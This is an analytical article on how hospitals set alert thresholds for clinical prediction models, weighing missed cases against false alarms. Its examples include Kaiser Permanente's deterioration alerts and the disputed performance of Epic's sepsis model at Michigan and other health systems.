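In one worked example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, or 120 scores in all. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, about 2,190 a year. With a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alerts that are correct) of 20%, roughly five of those six are false alarms. If the unit will tolerate only two alerts a day and wants at least one in three to be worth acting on, no more than 1.7% of scores may trigger an alert, and the PPV must be at least 33%. The developer looks for the threshold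 with the highest sensitivity within those limits. If no threshold meets them, the unit doesn't switch the model on, whereas a search for the "best" cut-off always produces one, even for a poor model.

Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that two alerts a day is not a recommendation, and that the right number depends on staffing, whether the alert interrupts anyone, and what happens when staff miss a deterioration. But the calculation doesn't count missed patients. If the system sends two alerts a day and a third are true, it produces two true alerts every three days. It therefore finds two-thirds of deteriorating patients if there is one a day, but only one in six if there are four.

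A fixed alert budget also means the threshold changes with the workload. In a bad winter more patients have high scores, so the unit has to raise the threshold to stay within two alerts, and a patient who would have triggered an alert in October may not trigger one in January.

An alert budget may allow far fewer alerts than a sensitivity target requires. To catch 90% of the windows before a deterioration, Boulanger's system would have to lower its cut-off to 0.023. It would then raise 21 alerts per patient per day, or 2.1 after the software merged repeated alerts into episodes. Even with merging, that is 42 alerts a day for 20 patients.

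Some wards work out how many alarms to allow by trial and error after launch. *The impact of wearable continuous vital sign monitoring on deterioration detection*, a systematic review, describes a programme that started at 11.4 alarms per patient per day. Every few days, staff reviewed the alarm data and asked clinical managers whether wider vital-sign limits would still be acceptable, and they eventually reduced the rate to 2. In another trial, a doctor visited the wards daily to adjust the limits, and two patients still withdrew because of "too many false alarms".

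### Staff capacity at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, chose its alert threshold and planned its staffing together. Its Advance Alert Monitor estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will, within the next 12 hours, die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes the preparations at two pilot hospitals. The "Workload and threshold" work group had to weigh sensitivity against the extra work for clinicians. For two weeks before launch, programmers phoned alerts to selected physicians to show them what sort of patient would trigger one.

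The hospitals agreed on a threshold of 8% before going live. At that level, staff would evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each one who went on to deteriorate, which clinicians felt was acceptable. On a calibrated score, an 8% threshold implies 11.5 false alarms for one more true alert, so the workload ratio the clinicians judged was very close to the exchange rate. The system would catch only about 25% of deteriorations, and all the normal ways of calling for help stayed in place.

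According to *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done*, Kaiser took the scores off frontline clinicians' screens when it extended the programme to its other 19 hospitals. Remote nurses now watch for alerts around the clock. They check the patient's chart and contact a rapid-response nurse in the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the physician. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports a staffing level of 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital, the number needed to keep one nurse on duty for all 168 hours of the week if each works 40.

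Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, report that the 8% threshold has a sensitivity of 49% and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Over the whole study, fewer than two patients per hospital per day reached the threshold, so one nurse per hospital seems to be enough to handle the alerts. The pilot scored patients every six hours and the later system scored them hourly, which may account for some of the increase since the pilot.

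Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold after the programme had started with 28,462 in which a patient reached it before the hospital had switched the alerts on. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for severity of illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme, equivalent to about 520 deaths avoided a year (95% confidence interval 209 to 831). Fewer patients went to intensive care. Mortality did not rise among patients who set off no alert, though they might have received less attention as a result of the programme.

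This is encouraging evidence, though not from a randomised trial. Kaiser drew lots for the order of only the first three hospitals and chose the order of the other 16 on practical grounds. Escobar and colleagues also looked for changes in monitoring and treatment that might explain the lower mortality and found nothing consistent, so they can't rule out a general improvement in the hospitals' culture. The study also doesn't show that 8% was the right threshold, because it compared the whole programme, including the nurses, with no programme and didn't test alternatives such as 5% or 12%.

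Setting a threshold this way requires enough staff. Escobar and colleagues note that many hospitals could not copy Kaiser's arrangement, which spreads the cost over 21 sites. Short-staffed services are under pressure to raise the threshold instead. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency*, a study of patients monitored at home, reports a calculation that small increases in the alert thresholds would save its nurses a lot of time, and describes the increases as relatively safe.

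Software can also interfere with the choice of threshold. Slides from Kaiser Permanente list the lack of decimal places in the displayed score as one of the problems in validating the model, and give the alert threshold as the example. In the final version, a displayed score of 5 means a risk of 8%.

### Precision first

Another way to protect staff is to require nearly every alert to be correct. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* (Li, Iscoe et al., 2026) describes a model, built for three American emergency departments, that flags arriving patients who probably have opioid use disorder. The alert prompts staff to consider these patients for the ADAPT clinical trial and for buprenorphine, a drug that reduces illicit opioid use and deaths.

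Li and colleagues put PPV and specificity ahead of sensitivity when they chose their threshold, because few staff were available to check whether patients were eligible and emergency departments are prone to alert fatigue. They also considered the expected number of alerts per shift. To catch some of the patients the model misses, separate rules trigger an alert if someone arrives with an opioid-related complaint, has had the overdose antidote naloxone on the way to hospital, or scores above 7 on a scale of withdrawal symptoms.

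Doctors then reviewed a sample of charts and found the disorder in 92 of the 103 patients the model had flagged, a PPV of 89%, and in five of the 114 it had not flagged. The model leaves about 97% of visits unflagged, so even a low rate of missed cases among them adds up. Scaled up to the 866,569 eligible visits in 2025, the results imply about 77 alerts a day and some 37,000 visits a year in which the model missed the disorder, for a sensitivity of only 40%. Because so few charts were reviewed, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 24% to 64%.

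Tests on past records show that a cut-off chosen for high precision can miss many patients. Lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.25 raised the share of patients found, among those labelled as having the disorder, from 55% to 89%, and reduced the PPV from 94.5% to 84.5%. In a test set of about 4,200 patients, the lower cut-off would have added roughly 130 true alerts and 50 false ones. Preferring 0.50 on those figures would mean judging a false alarm to be more than twice as bad as a missed patient. However, the labels covered only patients with more than 250 relevant diagnosis codes on file, and other patients are probably harder to find.

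The main objection is about who gets missed. The model learns from previous diagnoses and prescriptions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is most likely to miss people with the disorder who have had little earlier contact with the health system. These may also be the people for whom an emergency visit is the best chance of starting treatment. In the written account, the team says which error it preferred to make but doesn't quantify that preference. ADAPT has not yet reported whether the alerts lead to more treatment.

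### Doctors' past decisions

A researcher can also infer a threshold from what doctors already do. The simplest version is to collect cases with a known risk, record which ones doctors chose to treat, and find the risk at which half of the doctors would treat. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010) presents a statistical method of this kind, intended for decisions such as whether to treat raised pressure in the eye. It uses doctors' recommendations because doctors are poor at estimating the probabilities that earlier methods required.

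*Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* tests a model for emergency patients at a threshold of 42.3%, the probability at which earlier research found that half of primary care clinicians would treat a urinary infection. This threshold implies accepting 1.4 needless treatments to treat one more infection, which makes a needless course of antibiotics nearly three-quarters as bad as an untreated infection. Some specialists in antibiotic resistance might agree, but the clinicians probably didn't have such a definite comparison in mind.

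The method takes doctors' current habits as the standard, so if they prescribe too readily, a system that copies their threshold will too. Doctors also disagree with one another, and by definition half of them would not treat at the chosen probability. *The threshold model revisited* suggests that differing personal thresholds explain some of the large variation in medical practice, and cites evidence that doctors often act above or below the level given by the standard cost calculation. A threshold for treating a patient is also too high for an alert that only prompts a nurse to check on them.

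In the main analysis of the urinary infection study, the researchers use doctors' past performance more cleverly. They lowered the threshold one percentage point at a time until, in every demographic group they examined, the model missed a smaller share of infections than doctors had. The value judgement is clearly that no group should have more missed infections because of the model. The rule doesn't limit needless antibiotics, though, and the researchers present it as an exercise rather than a policy.

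### A recommended value

The easiest method is to accept the threshold that comes with the product. Epic, for example, suggests starting at 25. The unexplained 0.72 in Boulanger's system shows how badly an inherited threshold can fail. A supplier doesn't know how many nurses a ward has or what they will do with an alert. Boulanger concludes that every hospital must work out its own threshold from local data, because the event rate, the spread of scores and the relative seriousness of errors all vary. That is right for thresholds based on F1, a sensitivity target or a budget. But a threshold based on the relative seriousness of errors needs to change only if that seriousness changes, provided the score stays calibrated.

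Health authorities also recommend thresholds, and sometimes impose them. Hospitals in Queensland, Australia, use a score that converts vital signs into a number from 0 to 8 or more, with a compulsory response at each level, from more frequent observations up to an emergency call. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) report that one hospital with just over 1,000 beds handled about 150,000 of these alerts in 2019. That is roughly 0.4 per bed per day, about 14 times the rate at Kaiser, although the lower levels require much less work. In interviews with 15 nurses and doctors, doctors felt that the scores were arbitrary compared with the probability of a specific event. A clinician can't tell from such a score what trade-off the authority has made for the ward.

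### Which methods state their values

The table gives the exchange rate for each example, calculated from the published results where they allow it.

| Method | What people fix in advance | False alarms accepted per extra true alert |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical default (F1) | A formula | 5.5 at the derived cut-off, 0.4 at the inherited one |
| Target sensitivity (Utah) | 80% of cases, under 15 false alarms a day | 70 to 80 |
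| Alert budget (illustration) | Two alerts a day, a third of them true | Depends on the model and the patients |
| Staff capacity (Kaiser) | 8% risk, 10 to 12 evaluations per true alert | 11.5 |
| Precision first (opioid use disorder) | Priority for PPV | Not stated |
| Past decisions (urinary infection) | The risk at which half of clinicians treat | 1.4 |
| Recommended value | The supplier's or authority's number | Unknown without local results |

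The rates differ partly because false alarms have different consequences. In Utah a false alarm was a page and an email to the nurse in charge, at Kaiser it can take up two nurses and a physician, and in the urinary infection study it is a course of antibiotics. It makes sense to accept more false alarms when each one is less burdensome. But the Utah clinicians never saw the figure of 70 to 80 when they set their targets, and it might have surprised them.

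Kaiser's method comes closest to making its value judgements explicit, because the threshold is a probability and the clinicians who would do the work agreed beforehand how many patients they would check for each true alert. Li and colleagues say most openly which error they would rather make. A sensitivity target is explicit only about missed cases, and a budget only about workload, so a hospital that uses either should publish the other figure next to it. Boulanger sensibly adds that both figures should come from the same cut-off and the same way of counting alerts. F1 and recommended values disclose the least, since a hospital can adopt either without anyone discussing misses or false alarms.

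### Is an alert budget a fact about staffing?

A budget looks more like a fact than a value judgement, and for the person tuning the threshold this month, it is fixed. Two nurses on a night shift can make only so many extra checks, however bad anyone thinks it is to miss a case. Attention is limited too, as the Utah hospital learned when its clinicians disengaged.

The people who run a hospital can change how many alerts its staff can handle. Kaiser decided that its alerts justified a dedicated nurse at every hour of the day, then hired the nurses. Another hospital with the same model and the same patients could decide not to, and its staff would be able to handle fewer alerts as a result.

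In the invented hospital, the strict threshold produces 180 alerts per 1,000 patients and the loose one 422. If the staff can manage 200, only the strict threshold keeps within the limit. The loose threshold would flag 12 more patients with sepsis but require 242 extra checks. If each check takes ten minutes, that is about 40 hours of nursing time, or about 3.4 hours for each additional patient with sepsis. Whether that is a good use of a nurse's time depends on what else the nurse would be doing and on how much an earlier warning helps. A manager who treats the limit of 200 as fixed rejects the loose threshold without considering either.

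Hiring more staff is not always the right choice. Nurses are scarce, and the money for them comes out of other patients' care, so the calculation should include this as a cost of false alarms. Whenever a hospital sets a budget, it could make the judgement visible by recording how many cases it expects to miss and how many fewer it would miss with one more nurse.

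## The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan and the dispute over its threshold

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, ran the first version of Epic's sepsis model at a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended. In 2021 researchers at the university reported that at this threshold the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising an alert for nearly one patient in five. Epic replied that the threshold was too low. A second Michigan study, in 2024, suggested that the model had mostly picked out patients whom doctors were already testing or treating, and so the threshold wasn't the main problem.

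The case is partly out of date, because Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. But 125 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in May 2025, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

### The 2021 study

The research team, including the physicians Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation.

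At a threshold of 6, the model would have triggered alerts in 6,971 stays. Sepsis occurred in 843 of these, so the other 6,128 were false alarms, and 1,709 patients with sepsis would have triggered no alert. That gives a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the earlier study left out stays in which the live system could have alerted staff, so the alerts can't have changed the care the researchers were measuring.

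### Where the 6 came from

Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan Medicine's hospital operations committee chose the threshold and that Epic suggested a range of 5 to 8, but they don't give the committee's reasons. The choice was ordinary, since many other institutions used 5 or 6, according to Singh, whom Piatek cites in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

The first version's score, unlike the second's, was supposed to be the percentage chance that the patient would develop sepsis in the next six hours. Anyone who took the score at face value could infer from the threshold a willingness to accept about 16 false alarms for one more true alert.

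The score was too badly calibrated for that. If staff had re-examined a patient every time the score passed 6, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis that began within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation. So scores that predicted a risk of at least 6% over six hours corresponded to an actual risk of about 1% over four, and the two extra hours can hardly explain a gap that wide. The committee could have thought it was accepting 16 false alarms per case when nurses who responded to every alert would have faced over 100.

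### Was the alert better than no alert?

Counting each stay once favours the model. On that count, it produced 843 true alerts and 6,128 false ones, so the alerts have a positive net benefit only if the hospital would accept more than about 7 false alarms (6,128/843) for one more true alert. If the hospital would accept fewer, leaving the alerts off has the higher net benefit.

A hospital could also ignore the model and have staff check every patient. That would find the 1,709 cases the model missed and add 29,775 false alarms, or about 17 for each extra case. A hospital willing to accept more than 17 false alarms per extra case would do better to check everyone. The table gives the net benefit at four exchange rates, including the 10 and 30 used for the invented hospital and the 16 implied by a threshold of 6%.

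| False alarms accepted per extra true alert | No alerts | Alert at 6 | Check everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −0.010 | −0.120 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.027 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.035 |

So the alert was the best of the three policies for a hospital whose exchange rate was between about 7 and 17. Many reasonable people would choose a rate in that range, so the committee's threshold of 6 looks defensible on this count.

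But the calculation counts an alert as useful even when treatment had already begun. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics before sepsis set in or within three hours afterwards, without help from the alert. The other 183 did not receive them in that time. If only the alerts for those 183 patients are useful, the hospital has to accept 37 unhelpful alerts for each useful one.

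Even 37 might be acceptable. If a check takes ten minutes, that comes to about six hours of staff time for each late-treated patient the model flagged. But the model was hardly better than chance at finding these patients. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed also got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who didn't. In total, roughly 870 patients with sepsis got antibiotics late, and the model flagged 21% of them, compared with 18% of all stays. If the hospital had picked 6,971 stays at random, it would have expected to find about 157 of the late-treated patients, only 26 fewer than the model did.

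(The researchers wrote that the model "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician", and news reports repeated it. The 183 patients are 7% of everyone with sepsis, so the phrase makes the result sound worse than it was.)

Some of the other 660 alerts might still have helped, by getting patients antibiotics an hour sooner or moving them to a better-equipped ward. The count per stay also leaves out repeated warnings. Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, described a patient with lung disease whose record displayed a prompt about possible sepsis two or three times a day, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). Habib thought the nurses took each warning as a hint that they were failing the patient.

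### Epic's reply

Epic said that the study had tested a "hypothetical configuration". In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that such a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess more patients, but that attending physicians and nurses should have a higher one. It added that each health system has to balance missed cases against false alarms for each type of user. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reports Epic's further objections that the researchers had picked a threshold that "casts a wide net", that they had ignored the fine-tuning a hospital must do before launch, and that customers can see the model's full formula and inputs. Epic also counted the 183 patients as a success, because the model would probably have identified people staff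 might otherwise have missed.

Epic was right on the general principle, because the burden of a false alarm depends on who has to deal with it. A dedicated team can tolerate more false alarms than a nurse with six patients. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, also want researchers to evaluate separate thresholds for nurses and physicians.

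The reply is much weaker as a defence of the model's results. A hospital committee, not the researchers, had chosen the threshold of 6 for live use, from an Epic range that went no higher than 8. If 6 was too low for nurses and physicians, much of that range was too low as well. Ostermayer and colleagues describe 6 as the value Epic recommended. The Colorado study that Epic cited as evidence that the model worked had used a threshold of 5.

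The reply also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on the threshold a hospital picks. Dutta and colleagues describe the first version as a regression with fixed coefficients, so tuning it would have meant changing the threshold, who received the alerts or how staff responded, and none of these would have raised the AUROC. Seeing the formula wouldn't have raised it either, but an administrator who read the list of inputs might have noticed that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, which mattered later.

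Epic had a better argument when it compared the model with the simple rules that many hospitals already used for sepsis alerts. These rules, known as the SIRS criteria, are based on temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells. Epic's director of nursing informatics said that the model found about 10% more septic patients than SIRS and alerted on 27% fewer patients, as Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*. These figures come from Epic's own analysis. If they held at a given hospital, replacing the old rules with the model would be an improvement however the hospital weighed missed cases against false alarms, even if both alert systems were poor.

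### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from a disagreement about what the model was supposed to predict. When Epic developed the model, it counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objects to both choices in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, because hospitals bill differently and clinicians miss some cases. A model built this way learns to predict the cases clinicians noticed, at the time they noticed them.

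The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the CDC's surveillance definition, or if the patient had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. The team tested only scores from before the patient met the criteria.

The Colorado study shows how much these choices can matter. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) had a co-author from Epic and used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis. By that definition, patients had sepsis in 18% of 8,206 stays. The model had an AUROC of 0.73 and, at a threshold of 5, a sensitivity of 66% and a PPV of 44%.

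More than half of the difference between Colorado's PPV of 44% and Michigan's 12% comes from the base rate. With Colorado's sensitivity and specificity but Michigan's 7% base rate, the PPV would have been about 20%. The score also reached 5 late, a median of seven hours after staff had drawn the first blood sample for lactate, a test they often order because they suspect sepsis. Many of the alerts that the study counted as correct would therefore have given staff little new information.

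Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides simply define sepsis differently. That is generous, because although billing codes may be good enough for counting past cases, a model that dates sepsis to the doctor's first action is poorly suited to prompting that action. According to the AI Incident Database, Epic later explained that Sepsis-3, the definition it now uses, didn't exist when it developed the first model. But Sepsis-3 is the third international consensus definition, so earlier clinical definitions were available.

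Sepsis has no settled definition. When Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 198,494 hospital visits, they counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the CDC's definition and 2,366 under one adapted from Medicare's quality rules. The AUROCs were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94. At any fixed threshold, the number of missed cases depends on the definition, even though the patients and their scores are the same. Before a committee weighs missed cases against false alarms, it has to decide which patients the alert should catch.

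### Scores from before treatment

A patient can meet the clinical criteria for sepsis hours after a doctor has begun to suspect it. Kamran and colleagues therefore took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign of suspicion. They studied 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020, a period that includes all of the earlier study. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, and in 85% of those, one of the four orders came before the patient met the criteria.

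They then tested the same model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off for the scores it could use.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity at 6 | PPV at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 0.87, but the bottom row is the relevant one for a doctor who wants to hear about patients nobody has noticed yet. The PPV in that row is 5%, the same as the base rate, so a flagged patient was no more likely to develop sepsis than one picked at random.

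Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model was relying on clinicians' judgement, since its inputs included antibiotics. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when they excluded scores calculated after clinicians ordered a blood culture, which they tend to do when they strongly suspect sepsis. Excluding scores calculated after clinicians ordered fluids hardly changed the AUROC (0.61).

That explanation probably accounts for only part of the fall. Patients' records also contain less information early in a stay. They held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of suspicion, against 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15,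 so more than half of the fall in Epic's model may have come from the harder task of predicting sepsis earlier.

The test may also have understated both models' performance, because it used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission and usually had an order before that, whereas patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. Those who never had one of the four orders could contribute scores from the whole stay, so they had many more chances of a high one. This could explain a result below 0.5, and it's a reason not to conclude that Epic's score was worse than chance. But the 2021 figures also suggest that the score gave doctors little or no information before they acted, since the model flagged 21% of late-treated patients and 18% of all patients.

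### What a better threshold could have repaired

Michigan could have used the threshold to match the number of alerts to the staff who had to answer them. A higher threshold would have interrupted nurses less often but made each alert only slightly more reliable. A rough estimate can be made by assuming that the scores of patients with and without sepsis, suitably rescaled, form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.63. This reproduces the published result at a threshold of 6 quite closely. A threshold high enough to halve the false alarms, to about 3,060, would have caught just under a fifth of the sepsis cases instead of a third, and raised the PPV from 12% to only about 13%.

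A lower threshold would have suited the rapid response team in Epic's statement, but to catch 80% of the sepsis cases, the model would have had to flag nearly two-thirds of the patients without sepsis. A team with enough time to check that many patients could check almost everyone. Epic's phrase about casting a wide net is misleading for a threshold of 6, at which the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

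Changing the threshold could not make alerts arrive before the information they relied on. If a score barely separates patients with sepsis from those without it before a doctor acts, raising the threshold removes true and false alerts in nearly equal proportion, and the PPV stays close to the base rate. The hospital could still decide how many alerts to send, but fixing these problems meant changing the model's inputs and the definition of sepsis it learned from, or switching the model off.

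Epic had started work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. Hospitals can train it on their own patients, with Sepsis-3 as the outcome. When Dutta and colleagues repeated the before-treatment test on a locally trained version, its AUROC was still 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order.

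## Why one threshold behaves differently across hospitals, times and patients

Michigan Medicine has since moved to the second version of Epic's model, which needs a much lower threshold there than at other hospitals. When Wong and colleagues validated the model at four health systems, catching 60% of patients with sepsis required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

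| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

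Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 lies between the two extremes. At Michigan, it would miss more than 40% of sepsis cases, though it would produce fewer false alarms than a threshold of 14. At Emory, it would catch more than 60% of cases and flag more than 6% of the patients without sepsis. The two hospitals would therefore be making different trade-offs if both used 25.

Each hospital system had tuned the model to its own patients, so the formula behind a score of 25 differs slightly from one system to another. At the Boston hospitals where Tuttle and colleagues tested an untuned copy, a threshold of 25 caught 62% of cases.

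Setting every site to 60% sensitivity doesn't equalise the workload either. Michigan would get nearly seven false alarms for each true alert, and Emory would get three. MetroHealth had the best specificity of the four, but its positive predictive value (PPV) was only 20% because so few of its patients had sepsis. At Oregon's base rate of sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of nearly 50%.

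### Sicker patients and slower blood tests

Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the first version of the model used one formula everywhere and its results still varied widely. In the Michigan study published in 2021, a threshold of 6 flagged 18% of hospital stays. When Ostermayer and colleagues studied the same threshold at two public emergency departments in Houston, it flagged 5% of 145,885 visits. Sensitivity was 14.7% for sepsis that began within six hours of the alert, and 41.5% over the whole stay. (The lower figure leaves out 1,703 flagged patients whose sepsis fell outside the six hours. As a share of everyone with sepsis, only 10% had an alert in the six hours before it began.)

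Most emergency department patients are less ill than inpatients, so fewer of them reach any given score. The Houston alert also appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's record, so the number of alerts depended partly on how staff worked. Ostermayer and colleagues think the racial make-up of their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black, probably affected the results. This is a guess, since they don't report accuracy by race, and sepsis was about equally common in the three largest groups.

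Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to mid-2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model ranked patients less well in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for each hospital. In the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, was 0.54 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Where 4% had sepsis, it was 0.72. The pattern is much weaker among the other hospitals, one of which had a sepsis rate of 8.2% and an AUROC of 0.70.

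The likely reason is that sepsis is harder to pick out among people who are already very ill. In an emergency department, many patients have normal blood pressure and a minor complaint, and a model can easily rank them below someone with sepsis. In intensive care, almost everyone has abnormal readings. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, Dutta and colleagues found that the second version's AUROC, calculated per score, was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

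Individual measurements can also be less informative in one department than in another. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that, in one hospital, 95% of the clinical variables examined were associated with sepsis in the emergency department but only 38% in intensive care. Smaller numbers of patients may explain some of that difference. But in some departments, even routine tests such as the white blood cell count didn't distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. The machine-learning models in the study performed better than scores built on fixed rules.

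A higher base rate therefore raises the PPV by adding real cases, but it often comes with sicker patients whom the model ranks less well, which lowers the PPV. A calculation that changes the base rate but keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed captures only the first effect.

Sensitivity and specificity can differ a great deal between groups of patients at the same threshold. Patel and colleagues cite two studies that used a threshold of 45 for another Epic model, which predicts death within a year. Among patients with metastatic cancer, it identified 63% of those who died and wrongly flagged 30% of those who survived. Among people aged 65 or over living at home, it identified 23% of those who died and wrongly flagged 2% of those who survived.

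One response is to set a separate threshold for each type of patient. Dutta and colleagues found that the threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all hospital visits and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Even at 18, 36% of those admitted patients would have triggered an alert. Staff also don't know on arrival who will be admitted, so a hospital couldn't apply the higher threshold from the start.

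A hospital that runs its blood counts faster could also catch more sepsis with the same model and threshold. In a patient's first hour, the second version's scores are unreliable until a complete blood count comes back, and Epic recommends disregarding them until then. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, the thresholds in the table catch 54% of cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

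### When the patients change

In early 2020, the pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted how often the first version's scores reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 35% fewer patients (6,634) but 43% more alerts (1,363 a day). Two weeks later, the number of daily alerts passed 1,500.

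Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many patients who would rarely have triggered an alert were not there. Their absence raises the share of patients with alerts, but it can't raise the total number of alerts. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the 953 daily alerts would have come to about 14 for every 100 remaining patients. The actual figure was 21, so the hospitals must also have taken in patients with higher scores.

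Karandeep Singh told Piatek that nurses at Michigan Medicine reported a level of alerts that felt "untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. While it lasted, the pause had the same effect as a threshold too high for any patient to reach.

It's hard to say whether Michigan was right. Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been for patients in real danger. But they point out that hospitals had built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even an accurate alert could have prompted the wrong treatment for a virus. Michigan could instead have raised the threshold until the number of daily alerts returned to normal. That would have kept some alerts, but patients would have needed a higher score to trigger one just when they were sicker.

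Slower changes are easier to overlook. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019, with the threshold kept at a 10% risk. Per 100 later patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have at its original accuracy. Because both kinds of error increased, no new threshold could have restored the earlier results, and the hospital would have needed a better model.

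Such a decline isn't inevitable, at least in the short run. Dutta and colleagues checked week by week over five and a half months and found no decline.

### Alerts that affect their own measured accuracy

Once an alert is live, staff act on it, and their actions change the outcomes that the hospital later uses to judge the threshold. Suppose a model raises 100 alerts for septic shock, and 20 of those patients would develop shock without extra treatment. Doctors prevent half of these cases. The records then show 10 cases and a PPV of 10%, although the model was right about 20 patients. A manager who had been promised a PPV of 20% might raise the threshold, and some patients who would benefit from an alert would no longer trigger one.

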